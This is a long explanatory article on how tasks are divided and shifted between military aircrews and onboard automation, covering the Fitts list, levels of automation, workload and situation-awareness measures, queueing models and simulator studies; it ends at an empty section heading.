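# Adaptive automation in military cockpits: how tasks are divided and shifted between aircrews and onboard intelligent systems

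## Dividing tasks between an aircrew and a machine: the basic ideas

Adaptive automation changes, during a flight, which tasks the crew performs and which the machine performs. It is one answer to the wider problem of task allocation, or function allocation, which means assigning each job aboard an aircraft to a crew member, to the machine, or to both together. The US Federal Aviation Administration (2003), in *Automation*, defines automation as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function a person formerly carried out, a definition that includes even the autopilots of the 1930s. The onboard systems of military aircraft can now also navigate, plan routes, manage sensors and advise on tactics. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) notes that a UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter completed its first fully autonomous flight in 2022. Since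 either a person or a machine could do many of the jobs on board, somebody has to decide how to divide them.

### Two minutes in an attack helicopter

A scenario from a US Army research programme of the 1990s, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, gives an idea of what there is to divide. The programme built an associate system, a set of cooperating programs that tracks the mission and helps as a subordinate crew member would. Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, describes two pilots flying an attack and scout helicopter towards an area that they are to reconnoitre. An enemy threat appears that nobody had planned for. In roughly the next two minutes the following has to happen:

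- Manoeuvre so that the enemy is less likely to detect the helicopter. The pilot can fly this by hand, or an autopilot can follow a path that software has computed.
- Scan with the sensors to establish what the threat is and how large. The copilot can steer the sensors, or the machine can sweep them and combine the results.
- Send a spot report, a short message telling other units what the crew has found. The copilot can do it alone, the machine can prepare it for the copilot's approval, or the machine can send it with no approval at all.
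- Choose a combat position, if the crew decides to attack. The crew can pick one from the map, or software can recommend one.
- Select weapons and engage the targets. The copilot can do both, with the machine computing the aim.
- Assess the damage and leave the area. The crew can judge the result by eye or from sensor images, and either the crew or a route planner can find the way out.

Another ongoing task is keeping the right information on the screens. Each crew member in Miller's cockpit has three displays, and a copilot who was looking at a flight page needs a weapons page once the attack begins. The copilot can change the page manually, or software can do it.

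Miller spells out the alternatives for the spot report. The alternatives for the other jobs are illustrations, and an army might well rule some of them out, most obviously any that take the decision to fire away from a person.

### The Fitts list

The oldest systematic way to divide tasks between people and machines is to ask which does each task better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on human engineering for air navigation and traffic control. It contained eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. The statements are condensed below.

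| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast to control signals, and exerting great force with smoothness and precision |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
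| Reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general conclusion | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

On a literal reading of the list, the designer automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to people. Several entries fit the helicopter case easily. Miller notes that the sensors of the time could not detect some battlefield threats, such as small-arms fire, so a crew member who notices a muzzle flash on a hillside is using the human advantage in detecting and recognising faint signals. The crew also decides whether to attack or slip away, because that takes judgement. The machine does the deduction and calculation needed to work out from terrain data which slopes give the enemy a clear line of sight, and it follows a dozen sensor tracks at once.

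The spot report is harder to place because it belongs in both columns. Entering a position and a time in a standard format is routine, but working out what a group of vehicles is probably doing there takes induction and judgement. To apply the list, a designer must first break the job into smaller pieces, and the list includes no guidance on how small they should be.

Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious than many of their later readers. They were comparing people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later. They also recognised that cost, training and the maintenance of skills might affect the choice. Some entries are now out of date, most clearly the one on long-term storage of information. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US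 Nuclear Regulatory Commission that has not yet been peer reviewed, points out that machines now rival or exceed people in some tasks once thought uniquely human, and suggests that the two-column comparison may no longer have a role in future decisions. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a good approximation of why people automate things, though critics have objected to it on several grounds, including that it does not address tasks that shift between people and machines during operation.

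### Ten levels of automation

The three ways of sending the spot report differ in how much the machine does before a person has a say. Most later writers describe such differences with a scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were studying the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and aviation researchers later adopted the scale. Its wording has varied slightly; the version below follows Sheridan's from 1987, as listed in Prinzel's (2003) NASA memorandum, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*. The right-hand column applies the scale to the choice of a combat position.

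| Level | What the computer does | Choosing a combat position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew finds a position on the map |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The map shows every usable position |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The map shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The map marks a single recommended position |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | The copilot accepts, and the autopilot flies there |
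| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The autopilot turns towards the position after ten seconds unless the copilot cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The autopilot turns at once and a message announces it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The copilot has to ask why the helicopter turned |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if the computer so decides | The software determines whether a message appears |
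| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The crew has no part in the choice |

Miller's helicopter software recommended a position and displayed that position's scores on nine of the Army's criteria, which is level 4. The spot report is level 1 if the copilot prepares it alone, and level 5 if the machine prepares it and the copilot gives final approval. If the machine sends the report without approval, it is level 7 or above, depending on what the copilot learns afterwards.

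Although it falls in the middle of the scale, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters in a cockpit because it changes what happens when the crew is too busy to answer. At level 5 the machine does nothing without the crew's approval, while at level 6 it acts unless the crew objects. Which is safer depends on the task, since waiting for approval may mean a missed spot report, and acting without it may mean an unwanted turn towards the enemy.

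### Four stages of a task

A single number is often too coarse to describe the machine's share of the work, since a machine can do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The machine can do anywhere from none to all of the work in each class, so a complete description of a system gives a level for each. In the helicopter, pointing a sensor at the hillside is acquisition, concluding that the returns come from an air-defence vehicle is analysis, choosing to hide behind a ridge is decision, and flying there is action.

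Three cockpit functions show how the two schemes fit together:

- Data fusion. Software combines the reports arriving from several sensors and radio links into one picture of the battlefield. This is analysis, and the level is high, around 7 or more, because the software combines the reports without waiting for anyone to approve each match.
- A route planner with an "accept" window. This belongs to the decision stage. It stands at level 5 if accepting the route makes the aircraft follow it, and at level 4 if a pilot still has to fly the route by hand.
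- An autopilot holding an altitude. The pilot chooses the altitude without help, which is level 1 at the decision stage. The machine then makes every control movement needed to keep it, which puts the action stage near the top of the scale.

Used alone, the ten levels describe the autopilot worst, because its stages are automated to different degrees. Moving the controls is highly automated, but choosing the altitude is manual. Critics have raised deeper objections to both the levels and the stages, chiefly that automating a task changes the human work that remains.

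### Static, adaptable and adaptive allocation

Levels and stages describe how tasks are divided at one moment, not whether the division can change in flight or who has the authority to change it. Sheridan (2011) treats that question as separate from the level of automation in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*. According to Prinzel, researchers broadly agree that adaptive automation can operate anywhere from level 3 to level 9, so a high level doesn't show that a system is adaptive. Vogl and colleagues of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory distinguish three arrangements.

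In static allocation, the designer decides how tasks are divided. The crew can switch functions on and off, but the system does not respond to the crew's condition. The standard example is an autopilot that holds altitude.

With adaptable automation, the machine's share of the tasks can grow or shrink in flight, but only when the crew orders or approves the change. For example, a copilot might write spot reports by hand on a quiet stretch of the route. When contact with the enemy becomes likely, the copilot selects a setting in which the machine drafts each report for the copilot's approval, and later goes back to writing them by hand.

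In adaptive automation, the machine changes the division of tasks without being asked. In Miller's helicopter, the software recomputes the allocation whenever the set of active tasks changes. To assign an upcoming spot report, it chooses among options the pilots have authorised beforehand, weighing their stated preferences against benefits such as a lower estimated workload. If a threat appears, the software can therefore move the report from the copilot to the machine.

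A trigger is the event, measurement or prediction that causes such a change. It may come from the situation, as here, or from the crew. The possible crew measurements that Vogl and colleagues list include heart and brain recordings, eye tracking and task performance. A handover is the transfer of a task from crew to machine or back.

An autopilot holds a helicopter's altitude by feedback control. When a gust pushes the helicopter down, the autopilot measures the gap between the chosen altitude and the actual one and moves the controls to close it. This reaction doesn't make the autopilot adaptive, because the machine still holds the altitude and the pilot still does everything else. The autopilot would behave the same way if the pilot were bored, overwhelmed or unconscious. The division of tasks changed only when the pilot chose to switch the autopilot on. An adaptive autopilot would need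 a trigger to engage by itself, such as evidence that the pilot had stopped responding.

The line between static and adaptable systems is less sharp, since a pilot who engages an autopilot also chooses to change who is flying. Vogl and colleagues classify the autopilot as static because each mode fixes how the work is divided. They reserve "adaptable" for systems that let the crew adjust how much the machine does or what kind of help it gives. Many cockpits contain both kinds of system.

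### Workload and situation awareness

Workload comes up in almost every argument about how to divide tasks between an aircrew and a machine. It is the demand that tasks place on a person, relative to what that person can handle at the time, so the same tasks can be manageable for a rested crew and too much for a tired one. Too little work also does harm, and Vogl and colleagues count boredom and monotony among the hazards of heavy automation. In *Operator State Monitoring for Workload Prediction and Management*, Godfroy-Cooper, Miller and colleagues anticipate that the Army's next generation of helicopters will fly with greater agility, in poor visibility and in heavily contested areas, which is likely to place high demands on crews.

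The most common measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a flight or a simulator run the pilot rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly the pilot thinks the task went. In the full version the pilot also goes through all fifteen possible pairs of the six and says which of each pair contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor wins is its weight, so the weights add up to fifteen, and the overall score is

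workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

A copilot might rate mental demand 80 with a weight of 5, time pressure 90 with a weight of 4, effort 70 with a weight of 3, performance 40 with a weight of 2, frustration 50 with a weight of 1, and physical demand 30 with a weight of 0. The products sum to 1,100, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 73. Many experimenters skip the weights and average the six ratings. Either way, the score reflects how a person remembers the whole run, so it can help compare two cockpit designs but can't help a machine decide, in the middle of an attack, whether to take over the spot report.

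Situation awareness means noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who called these perception, comprehension and projection. A helicopter copilot who sees a new symbol on the map has perceived it. Comprehension is knowing that the symbol stands for an air-defence vehicle with a clear view of the helicopter's route, and projection is realising that the helicopter will come within the vehicle's range in twenty seconds.

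Endsley's method measures situation awareness by freezing a simulation. At a moment the pilots cannot predict, the experimenter stops the run, blanks the displays and asks questions such as where the nearest threat is, whether it can see them, and what it will be able to hit if they hold their course. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record of the situation. The score is the proportion of correct answers, usually calculated separately for each kind of question. Because it compares answers with facts, the method identifies pilots who feel well informed but are wrong. However, it interrupts the task, relies partly on memory, and cannot be used in real flight.

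Experimenters need to measure both workload and situation awareness because a change that improves one can worsen the other. A machine that runs the sensor scan and sends the report may lower the copilot's workload but leave the copilot knowing less about the enemy. The designers of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate therefore set out to manage the crew's information without raising workload or reducing situation awareness.

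### Four views of the division

Some designers would fix the division of tasks at design time, so that testers can examine it and crews can learn it before they need it. Advocates of adaptive automation want the machine to shift tasks by itself, because they think an overloaded crew has little attention left to ask for a change. Advocates of adaptable automation also want the division to change in flight, but only when the crew orders or approves it. The most far-reaching proposal replaces a crew member with the machine, so that one person flies an aircraft that used to need two.

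Much of the disagreement is about questions that experiments and flight tests can help answer. These include whether a machine can work out what a crew is trying to do and tell when the crew needs help, how well a pilot takes back a task that a machine has been doing, and whether handovers go better when the crew or the machine orders them. Another question is which of the second crew member's jobs a machine can do when that person's seat is empty.

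## The case for fixing the division of tasks at design time

When a designer fixes the division of tasks before an aircraft enters service, the crew can learn it once and rely on it. A copilot who always writes the spot report has practised it in training and knows during an attack that nobody else will write it. Feigh and Pritchett (2014) argue in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* that people can plan ahead when they can predict their surroundings and spend more time reacting when they cannot, and that changing the division of tasks during the work makes those surroundings less predictable.

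A fixed division of tasks also makes responsibility easier to trace. If a false spot report goes out, investigators can check the design documents to see whether reporting was the crew's job or the system's. In a cockpit that shifts tasks by itself, they would first have to establish who had the job at that moment and whether the crew knew.

A fixed division also spares crews some, but not all, of the unexpected mode changes that its supporters say it prevents. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a Georgia Institute of Technology report for NASA, describes a vertical-navigation button that commands one of several behaviours, depending on factors such as the aircraft's position relative to its computed path and the altitude that air traffic control has cleared. A pilot can press the button expecting one behaviour and get another, even though the division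 of tasks has not changed.

### Counting the configurations

The most practical argument for a fixed division is that it requires less testing. Suppose a cockpit has ten tasks, and either the crew or the machine can perform each one. If the designer fixes all ten assignments, testers have one configuration to examine. If the machine may reassign any task in flight, they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which would take 256 hours at fifteen minutes of simulator time each. The machine can move any one of the ten tasks from each configuration, so there are also 10,240 possible handovers, which would take another 2,560 hours to test at the same rate. If several tasks can move at once, the number of possible handovers rises to 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552.

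Each configuration would also need more than one run. Johnson and colleagues simulated an airliner's arrival and approach with four divisions of the work, ranging from highly automated to mostly manual. They combined each division with four scenarios, three patterns of pilot behaviour and three limits on how much the pilot could do at once, which made 36 combinations per division and 144 in total. At the same rate, 1,024 configurations would need 36,864 runs.

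Testers could skip most of these if the tasks did not affect one another, but in a cockpit they often do. Feigh and Pritchett give the example of a pilot who flies with the control column while an autothrottle manages the engines. When the autothrottle changes the speed, the aircraft's pitch changes and the pilot has to compensate, which a test of either task alone would miss.

Reviewers also lack settled criteria for judging systems that reallocate tasks. Dickerson and colleagues cite an evaluation of the US nuclear regulator's guidance. The evaluation found the guidance sufficient for reviewing some aspects of adaptive automation, such as monitoring and failure detection, but not for reviewing its configurations, its triggers or the operators' changing roles.

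A static cockpit can have more configurations to test than an adaptive one. Its crew can still switch functions on and off, and ten independent switches give 1,024 combinations. The designer of an adaptive cockpit could permit only four preset configurations, which leaves twelve transitions to test. The amount of testing depends on how many configurations the designer permits, whether the crew or the machine selects them. A static design still has one clear advantage, because testers do not have to check whether the machine changes the division of tasks at the right moment.

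### How designers choose a division

The designer still has to decide which fixed division to adopt. One method, based on the Fitts list, gives each task to the human or the machine, whichever performs it better. *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, a paper on the design of complex control systems, notes that most methods begin with this comparison and only then consider matters such as cost, regulations and workers' health and safety.

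Another method is to automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to the crew. Feigh and Pritchett call this leftover allocation, a term from Robert Bailey's 1982 work, and observe that designers can do this unintentionally when they focus on what the machine can do. Software works best in standard situations that a programmer can define in advance, so the crew is left to handle emergencies and to spend the rest of the flight monitoring the machine, a job people do poorly.

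Dividing tasks economically means comparing the cost of selecting, training and paying someone to do a task with the cost of building and maintaining a machine to do it. The result can depend on factors outside the cockpit, such as fleet size. An army with 700 helicopters can spread the cost of developing spot-report software over many more aircraft than an army with 40, so the two might reasonably divide the same task differently.

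These methods can all go wrong if the designer considers each task in isolation. Feigh and Pritchett place five requirements on a sound allocation, illustrated here with the attack helicopter:

- Each person or machine must be capable of every task it holds. Software that identifies vehicles only in clear weather does not meet this requirement if the helicopter also flies in fog.
- Each must be capable of all its tasks together. A copilot may be able to steer the sensors, write the report and choose a combat position, but not in the same thirty seconds.
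- The team must be able to coordinate the work with reasonable effort. Software that interrupts the copilot for every new sensor track may cost more attention than it saves.
- The allocation must suit the way the work unfolds. It should respect established procedures and leave the crew room to change strategy when the situation changes.
- Designers must choose the allocation deliberately, and early. Once they have built the software and displays, a redesign may cost so much that they try to solve the problem with training and procedures instead.

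### Authority and responsibility

Feigh and Pritchett also warn against a mismatch between authority and responsibility. They use authority to mean who carries out a task during operations, and responsibility to mean who is accountable for the outcome, organisationally and legally. A machine can have authority but not responsibility. If software sends the spot report without approval and the copilot remains accountable for errors, a careful copilot will check every report, and this monitoring will offset some of the work saved. A copilot who has no good way to check can only trust the software or switch it off. *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, a companion paper, includes this mismatch among eight issues that designers can measure in simulations or real operations.

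Charles Billings, a physician and aviation-safety scientist at NASA, built a design doctrine called human-centred automation on the same concern, and set it out in a NASA report in 1991 and a book in 1997. Billings reasoned that because pilots bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, they must be in command. To command effectively they must be involved, and to be involved they must be informed. They must be able to monitor the automation, so it has to be predictable. The automation must also monitor the pilots. Pilots must be able to tell what the automation is going to do, and the automation must have information about what the pilots intend to do.

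An autopilot that turns the helicopter and explains itself only when the copilot asks would fail this standard, even if the turn was good. The demand for predictability favours a fixed division. But Billings's principles do not specify who should scan the hillside, and a crew that orders every change to the division is arguably still in command. The requirement that the machine monitor the pilots even suits adaptive automation, which needs that information to trigger changes in the division.

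Designers can fix authority in advance in opposite ways. In *Driving automation*, Young contrasts the Airbus A320 and A340, whose "hard" protection can override the pilot to prevent an error, with the Boeing 777, whose "soft" protection leaves the pilot the final say. Both designs are fixed, so crews can learn them and testers can examine them. The Airbus design is harder to reconcile with Billings's rule, because the pilot stays responsible for the flight even though the automation can override the pilot's commands.

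### The objection to substitution

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation changes the nature of human work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They therefore reject the assumption, made by methods that compare people with machines, that a task stays the same when it passes from one to the other. Counting who does what cannot capture how the work changes. They want designers to ask how people and machines can "get along together".

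Automating the spot report creates new tasks for the copilot. Without automation, the copilot studies the vehicles, identifies them and enters the message. When software drafts the message, the copilot has to know which sensor tracks it used, judge whether the draft is plausible, notice any omissions and correct the draft in time. A list of the original tasks would not include this work.

Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, make the argument with the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship's satellite receiver had lost its antenna signal and was estimating the position from speed and heading, and the autopilot steered by those estimates for more than a day. The machine had taken over plotting the position, and the officers now had to notice when the plot was wrong. One accident cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows how a bridge crew can lose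 track of a job that the designers thought they had simply moved.

Advocates of static allocation can accept much of this objection. Every division of tasks creates coordination work, but with a fixed division the crew has to learn only one version of it. Changing the division in flight adds the work of coordinating the changes. The objection is stronger against the idea that a designer can calculate the right division from a table of human and machine abilities. Feigh and Pritchett likewise observe that many problems become visible only in detailed simulation or actual operations.

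### The dispute over levels of automation

Some designers use a level of automation as shorthand for the division of tasks they want. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, urged the Pentagon to abandon the practice. The board's task force had reviewed many of the department's own studies of levels and called them counter-productive because they directed attention to the computer rather than to its collaboration with the operator. The studies also suggested that a vehicle could operate at one level for a whole mission, although a real system may perform several functions at once, some under close human control and others delegated to the computer. According to the task force, programmes that used the levels as a development roadmap had produced specific functions but no resilient overall capability.

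The task force proposed that designers state explicitly which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer. They would then examine that division at each level of command, from the operator of a single vehicle up to the mission commander, and in each phase of the mission, since the best allocation may change between phases. They would also consider trade-offs across the whole system. For example, software tuned to give optimal answers in expected situations tends to be brittle in unexpected ones. The task force was writing mainly about unmanned vehicles, whose operators are usually somewhere else, but an aircrew faces the same mixture of functions. Its advice supports deliberate design but counts against using a single division for the whole flight.

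Human-factors researchers held their own debate over levels of automation in 2018, in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped to develop one of the scales, wrote the lead article. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the criticisms he discussed included that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. Kaber still wanted to keep the levels. His remedy, explained in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), was to describe each one in more detail, including its effects on performance, workload and situation awareness in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

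Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not fix a faulty concept. They mainly criticized a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. In those four, most of the correlations that Jamieson and Skraaning list are zero, and the others conflict. Routine performance rose with automation among airline pilots but fell among military personnel working outside their speciality.

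They also noted that several airlines had written policies around a strict hierarchy of automation levels and later dropped them, because pilots select the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features independently and in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Other contributors defended a smaller role for levels of automation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified it in places and elaborated it in others. Mica Endsley also thought the approach useful but too narrow by itself. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treats the level as one design choice among several, along with which function to automate and when. Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote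 the original ten-level scale, doubted that dividing functions could become a science and expected design to keep relying largely on experience and trial and error.

In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning published an experiment with licensed nuclear operators and reported no sign of the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) answered in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested it. A valve failed in the simulated plant, but the automation that guided the operators through their procedures kept working. The study also did not measure routine performance. Both gaps are serious, since the claim is about what happens when the automation itself fails. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that their own evidence included too few professionals in realistic settings, and they called the question open. The levels give cockpit designers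 a convenient vocabulary for comparing early concepts, but they cannot yet predict which fixed division will work for a trained crew, so designers have to test prototypes with pilots.

### When demand swings within one mission

Even a well-tested fixed division has to serve both the quiet and the busy parts of a flight. Suppose the copilot's tasks take 15 seconds of attention per minute on the way to the target area and 80 after contact with the enemy. Because 80 seconds of work doesn't fit in a minute, the designer gives the sensor scan to the machine. If the scan took 30 of the 80 seconds, the copilot now has a manageable 50. But if it also took 10 of the 15 seconds in transit, the copilot has only 5 seconds of work per minute for most of the flight. Keeping the scan manual would make the transit more engaging but leave the copilot with too much work during the attack.

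Feigh and Pritchett describe a similar pattern in real operations, where automation usually lowers average workload but can cause sudden peaks when conditions exceed what it can handle or when it needs a lot of input at short notice. Designers can easily see and correct a workload that is always too high, but short peaks are harder to predict. An allocation that prescribes too much can also prevent crews from adapting, and they then tend to work around the automation or stop using it.

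A static cockpit can partly remedy this with a switch that lets the copilot scan by hand in transit and turn on the automatic scan before the attack. This works well when the crew sees the busy period coming. But in Miller's scenario nobody had planned for the threat, and the copilot would have to notice the overload, remember the switch and operate it during the two busiest minutes of the mission.

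## The case for a machine that reallocates tasks by itself

Advocates of adaptive automation want the machine to operate that switch. The software would start the automatic scan when the copilot fell behind or a new threat was about to cause an overload, and return the job when the workload fell.

### How the idea developed

William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, dated the idea to 1974 and a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. According to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), the investigators first concentrated on getting the technology to work, then found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable courses of action that conflicted. To avoid these conflicts, they had to decide who should do what. The Fitts list frustrated them because in many situations either the pilot or the computer could do the job acceptably. In those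 cases, the designer did not have to choose between them in advance.

In the mid-1970s, Rouse's *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations* considered static and dynamic allocation in a simulated failure-detection task. *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations* (Rouse, 1977) proposed that people and computers should have overlapping responsibilities. *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations* (Chu and Rouse, 1979) then suggested using the computer as a backup decision-maker that takes over when the human's workload becomes excessive and hands responsibility back once the workload is acceptable again. Rouse later called this kind of help adaptive aiding.

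The US Navy took up the idea for fighters and other tactical aircraft. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues argued for it in a 1992 report to the Naval Air Warfare Center, *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. They quote Rouse's recollection that pilots' comments in 1974 and 1975 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", and that by 1987 pilots were quite positive but still conservative.

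### Why a fixed division would often be wrong

The argument starts from changes in demand during a mission, such as the copilot's shift from a quiet transit to a busy attack. Capacity also varies. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that pilots cope with time pressure in different ways, and that a superior pilot may have attention to spare in a situation that takes all of an average pilot's. Automation designed for the average pilot therefore wastes some of the superior pilot's skill and, by the same reasoning, leaves a weaker or more tired pilot with too much to do. If both demand and capacity keep changing, any fixed division of tasks will be wrong for much of the flight.

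The argument so far supports any division of tasks that can change in flight, including one the crew controls. The case for letting the machine start the change is that pilots are least able to arrange help when they most need it. Inagaki quotes Rouse's 1988 point that a person with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Inagaki also cites an experiment in which fatigued people were less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to use it.

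This last step depends on how much effort asking takes. Pressing one button is much less work than scanning a hillside with sensors, so a busy copilot might still manage to ask. The argument is more convincing when the overload is sudden, or when the copilot is too absorbed in one task to notice the others piling up.

The Navy researchers wanted to keep workload near a suitable level by taking tasks from the pilot in busy periods and returning them in quiet ones. They acknowledged that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the benefits of adaptive automation in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, and they described most of the available design guidance as "armchair" analysis.

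### The pilot as a queue

Rouse's group used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out when the computer should help. Tasks are the customers and the pilot is the server. Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, added the computer as a second server. They assumed that both servers make mistakes and communicate imperfectly. They built a simulator in which a person flew along a mapped route with a joystick while watching a set of dials. When a needle pointed downwards, the person had to key in the number of the faulty subsystem and work through a checklist.

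Some illustrative numbers show why a queue matters. Suppose six tasks a minute reach a pilot and each takes eight seconds on average. The pilot is busy for 48 seconds of every minute, or 80% of the time. The twelve spare seconds might seem to leave plenty of room, but tasks do not arrive at neat intervals, and several may come while the pilot is still dealing with a long one. If both the arrivals and the task times are random, the average wait before the pilot starts a task is

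wait = average task time × busy fraction ÷ (1 − busy fraction).

With these figures, the wait is 8 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 32 seconds. If the machine takes two of the six tasks, the pilot is busy 53% of the time and the wait falls to about 9 seconds. Reducing the pilot's work by a third therefore shortens the wait by more than 70%. The same formula gives the following results at other rates.

| Tasks per minute for the pilot | Time busy | Average wait |
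|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 40% | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 53% | 9 seconds |
| 6 | 80% | 32 seconds |
| 7 | 93% | 112 seconds |

When a pilot has only three tasks a minute, taking over a third of them saves about two seconds of waiting. During an attack, taking over the same share saves 23 seconds. Rouse and colleagues cite a similar result from the queueing literature. In a mathematical model with two service channels, assigning each arrival according to the current state of the queues cut costs by up to 30% compared with a static rule. The gain was greatest when the system was close to full load and insignificant when the load was far below that.

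The computer also needs a rule for when to start and stop helping. Several of the models that Rouse and colleagues reviewed use two thresholds. For example, the computer might begin taking tasks when more than four are waiting and stop when only one is left. The gap between the two numbers keeps it from switching on and off every few seconds.

The formula behind the table assumes that tasks arrive independently at a steady average rate and that their durations vary randomly, with many short tasks and a few long ones. It also assumes that the pilot handles tasks one at a time in order of arrival, never abandons one, and does not speed up under pressure. The waits are long-run averages, and a two-minute attack may be too short for the queue to reach them.

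Most of these assumptions fail in a cockpit. A single threat requires a manoeuvre, a sensor scan and a spot report almost at once, so tasks come in clusters and waits can be longer than the formula predicts. But pilots deal with urgent tasks first, drop minor ones and can often talk while steering, which shortens the waits for the most important tasks.

Flying is a particular difficulty because the task is never finished. In *A queueing model of pilot decision making in a multi-task flight management situation*, Walden and Rouse (1977) modelled how a pilot shares time between control and monitoring. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, their version published the next year let flying interrupt other work whenever the displayed error grew large enough. In the accompanying experiment, people took longer to deal with a subsystem fault when they also had to fly, but a more difficult route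 did not increase that time further.

The example also assumes that the pilot can forget about the two tasks the machine has taken. If the pilot has to check each one and a check takes four seconds on average, the pilot is busy 67% of the time and the wait is about 14 seconds instead of 9. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the machine provides no relief.

### What the machine can shift

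The machine does not have to take a task over completely. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of Navy research papers, distinguishes between moving a whole task, moving part of it, and transforming it so that it makes different demands on the pilot. Other changes affect when the pilot does a task and what the displays show. In the attack helicopter, the possibilities include:

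- A whole task. The software takes over the sensor scan, from steering the sensors to marking what they find.
- Part of a task. The software steers the sensors and the copilot identifies the vehicles.
- The timing of a task. The software holds back a routine maintenance message until the attack is over. Some airliners already do something similar, and Inagaki gives the example of a fire bell that stays silent during take-off until the aircraft has reached about 400 feet or a set time has passed.
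- The information shown. The software removes map symbols that have nothing to do with the attack, or reads a warning aloud so that the copilot can keep looking outside.

Splitting a task between a person and automation can make it harder for the person. In one of the experiments in Morrison's collection, people watched engine dials, managed fuel and kept a moving target centred. Their workload went up when the automation responded to some of the dial signals and left the rest to them, because they now had to work out whose job it was to respond to each signal. A copilot who shares the sensor scan with software could have the same problem if it is unclear who does what.

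### Tests in simulators

Scallen and Hancock (2001), in *Implementing adaptive function allocation*, tested adaptive allocation in an aviation simulation that combined tracking, monitoring the aircraft's systems and identifying targets. Tracking got worse when a surface target first appeared, because the pilot had another task to attend to, but adaptive allocation countered that drop. The pilots also estimated time more accurately and monitored the systems better, even though the automation had not changed the monitoring task. This suggests that relief on one task can free attention for others, as the queueing model predicts.

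The simulation also showed a drawback, as tracking became more variable when the automation took only part of a task. Scallen and Hancock concluded that designers should base the rules for shifting tasks on both measures of the pilot's performance and events in the mission.

Researchers compared fixed and changing schedules of automation in a simulation of air traffic control. One of their measures of workload was controllers' pupil diameter, which tends to increase with mental effort. When traffic was heavy, pupil diameter was about the same whether the automation was always off or always on, possibly because effort had already reached its ceiling. The physiological measurements still suggested that shifting tasks during the work could keep workload under control. The researchers added that automation might have to relieve controllers less than it could, to keep them involved.

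How often the machine shifts tasks also matters. Inagaki describes an earlier experiment by Scallen, Hancock and a colleague in which tracking alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Switching too frequently disrupted performance. An adaptive cockpit that reallocated tasks at every small rise in workload could therefore add to the crew's difficulties.

These results support changing the division of tasks in flight, but they do not show that the machine should initiate the change. That would require a comparison with crews who initiate changes themselves.

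### Who should decide when an engine fails

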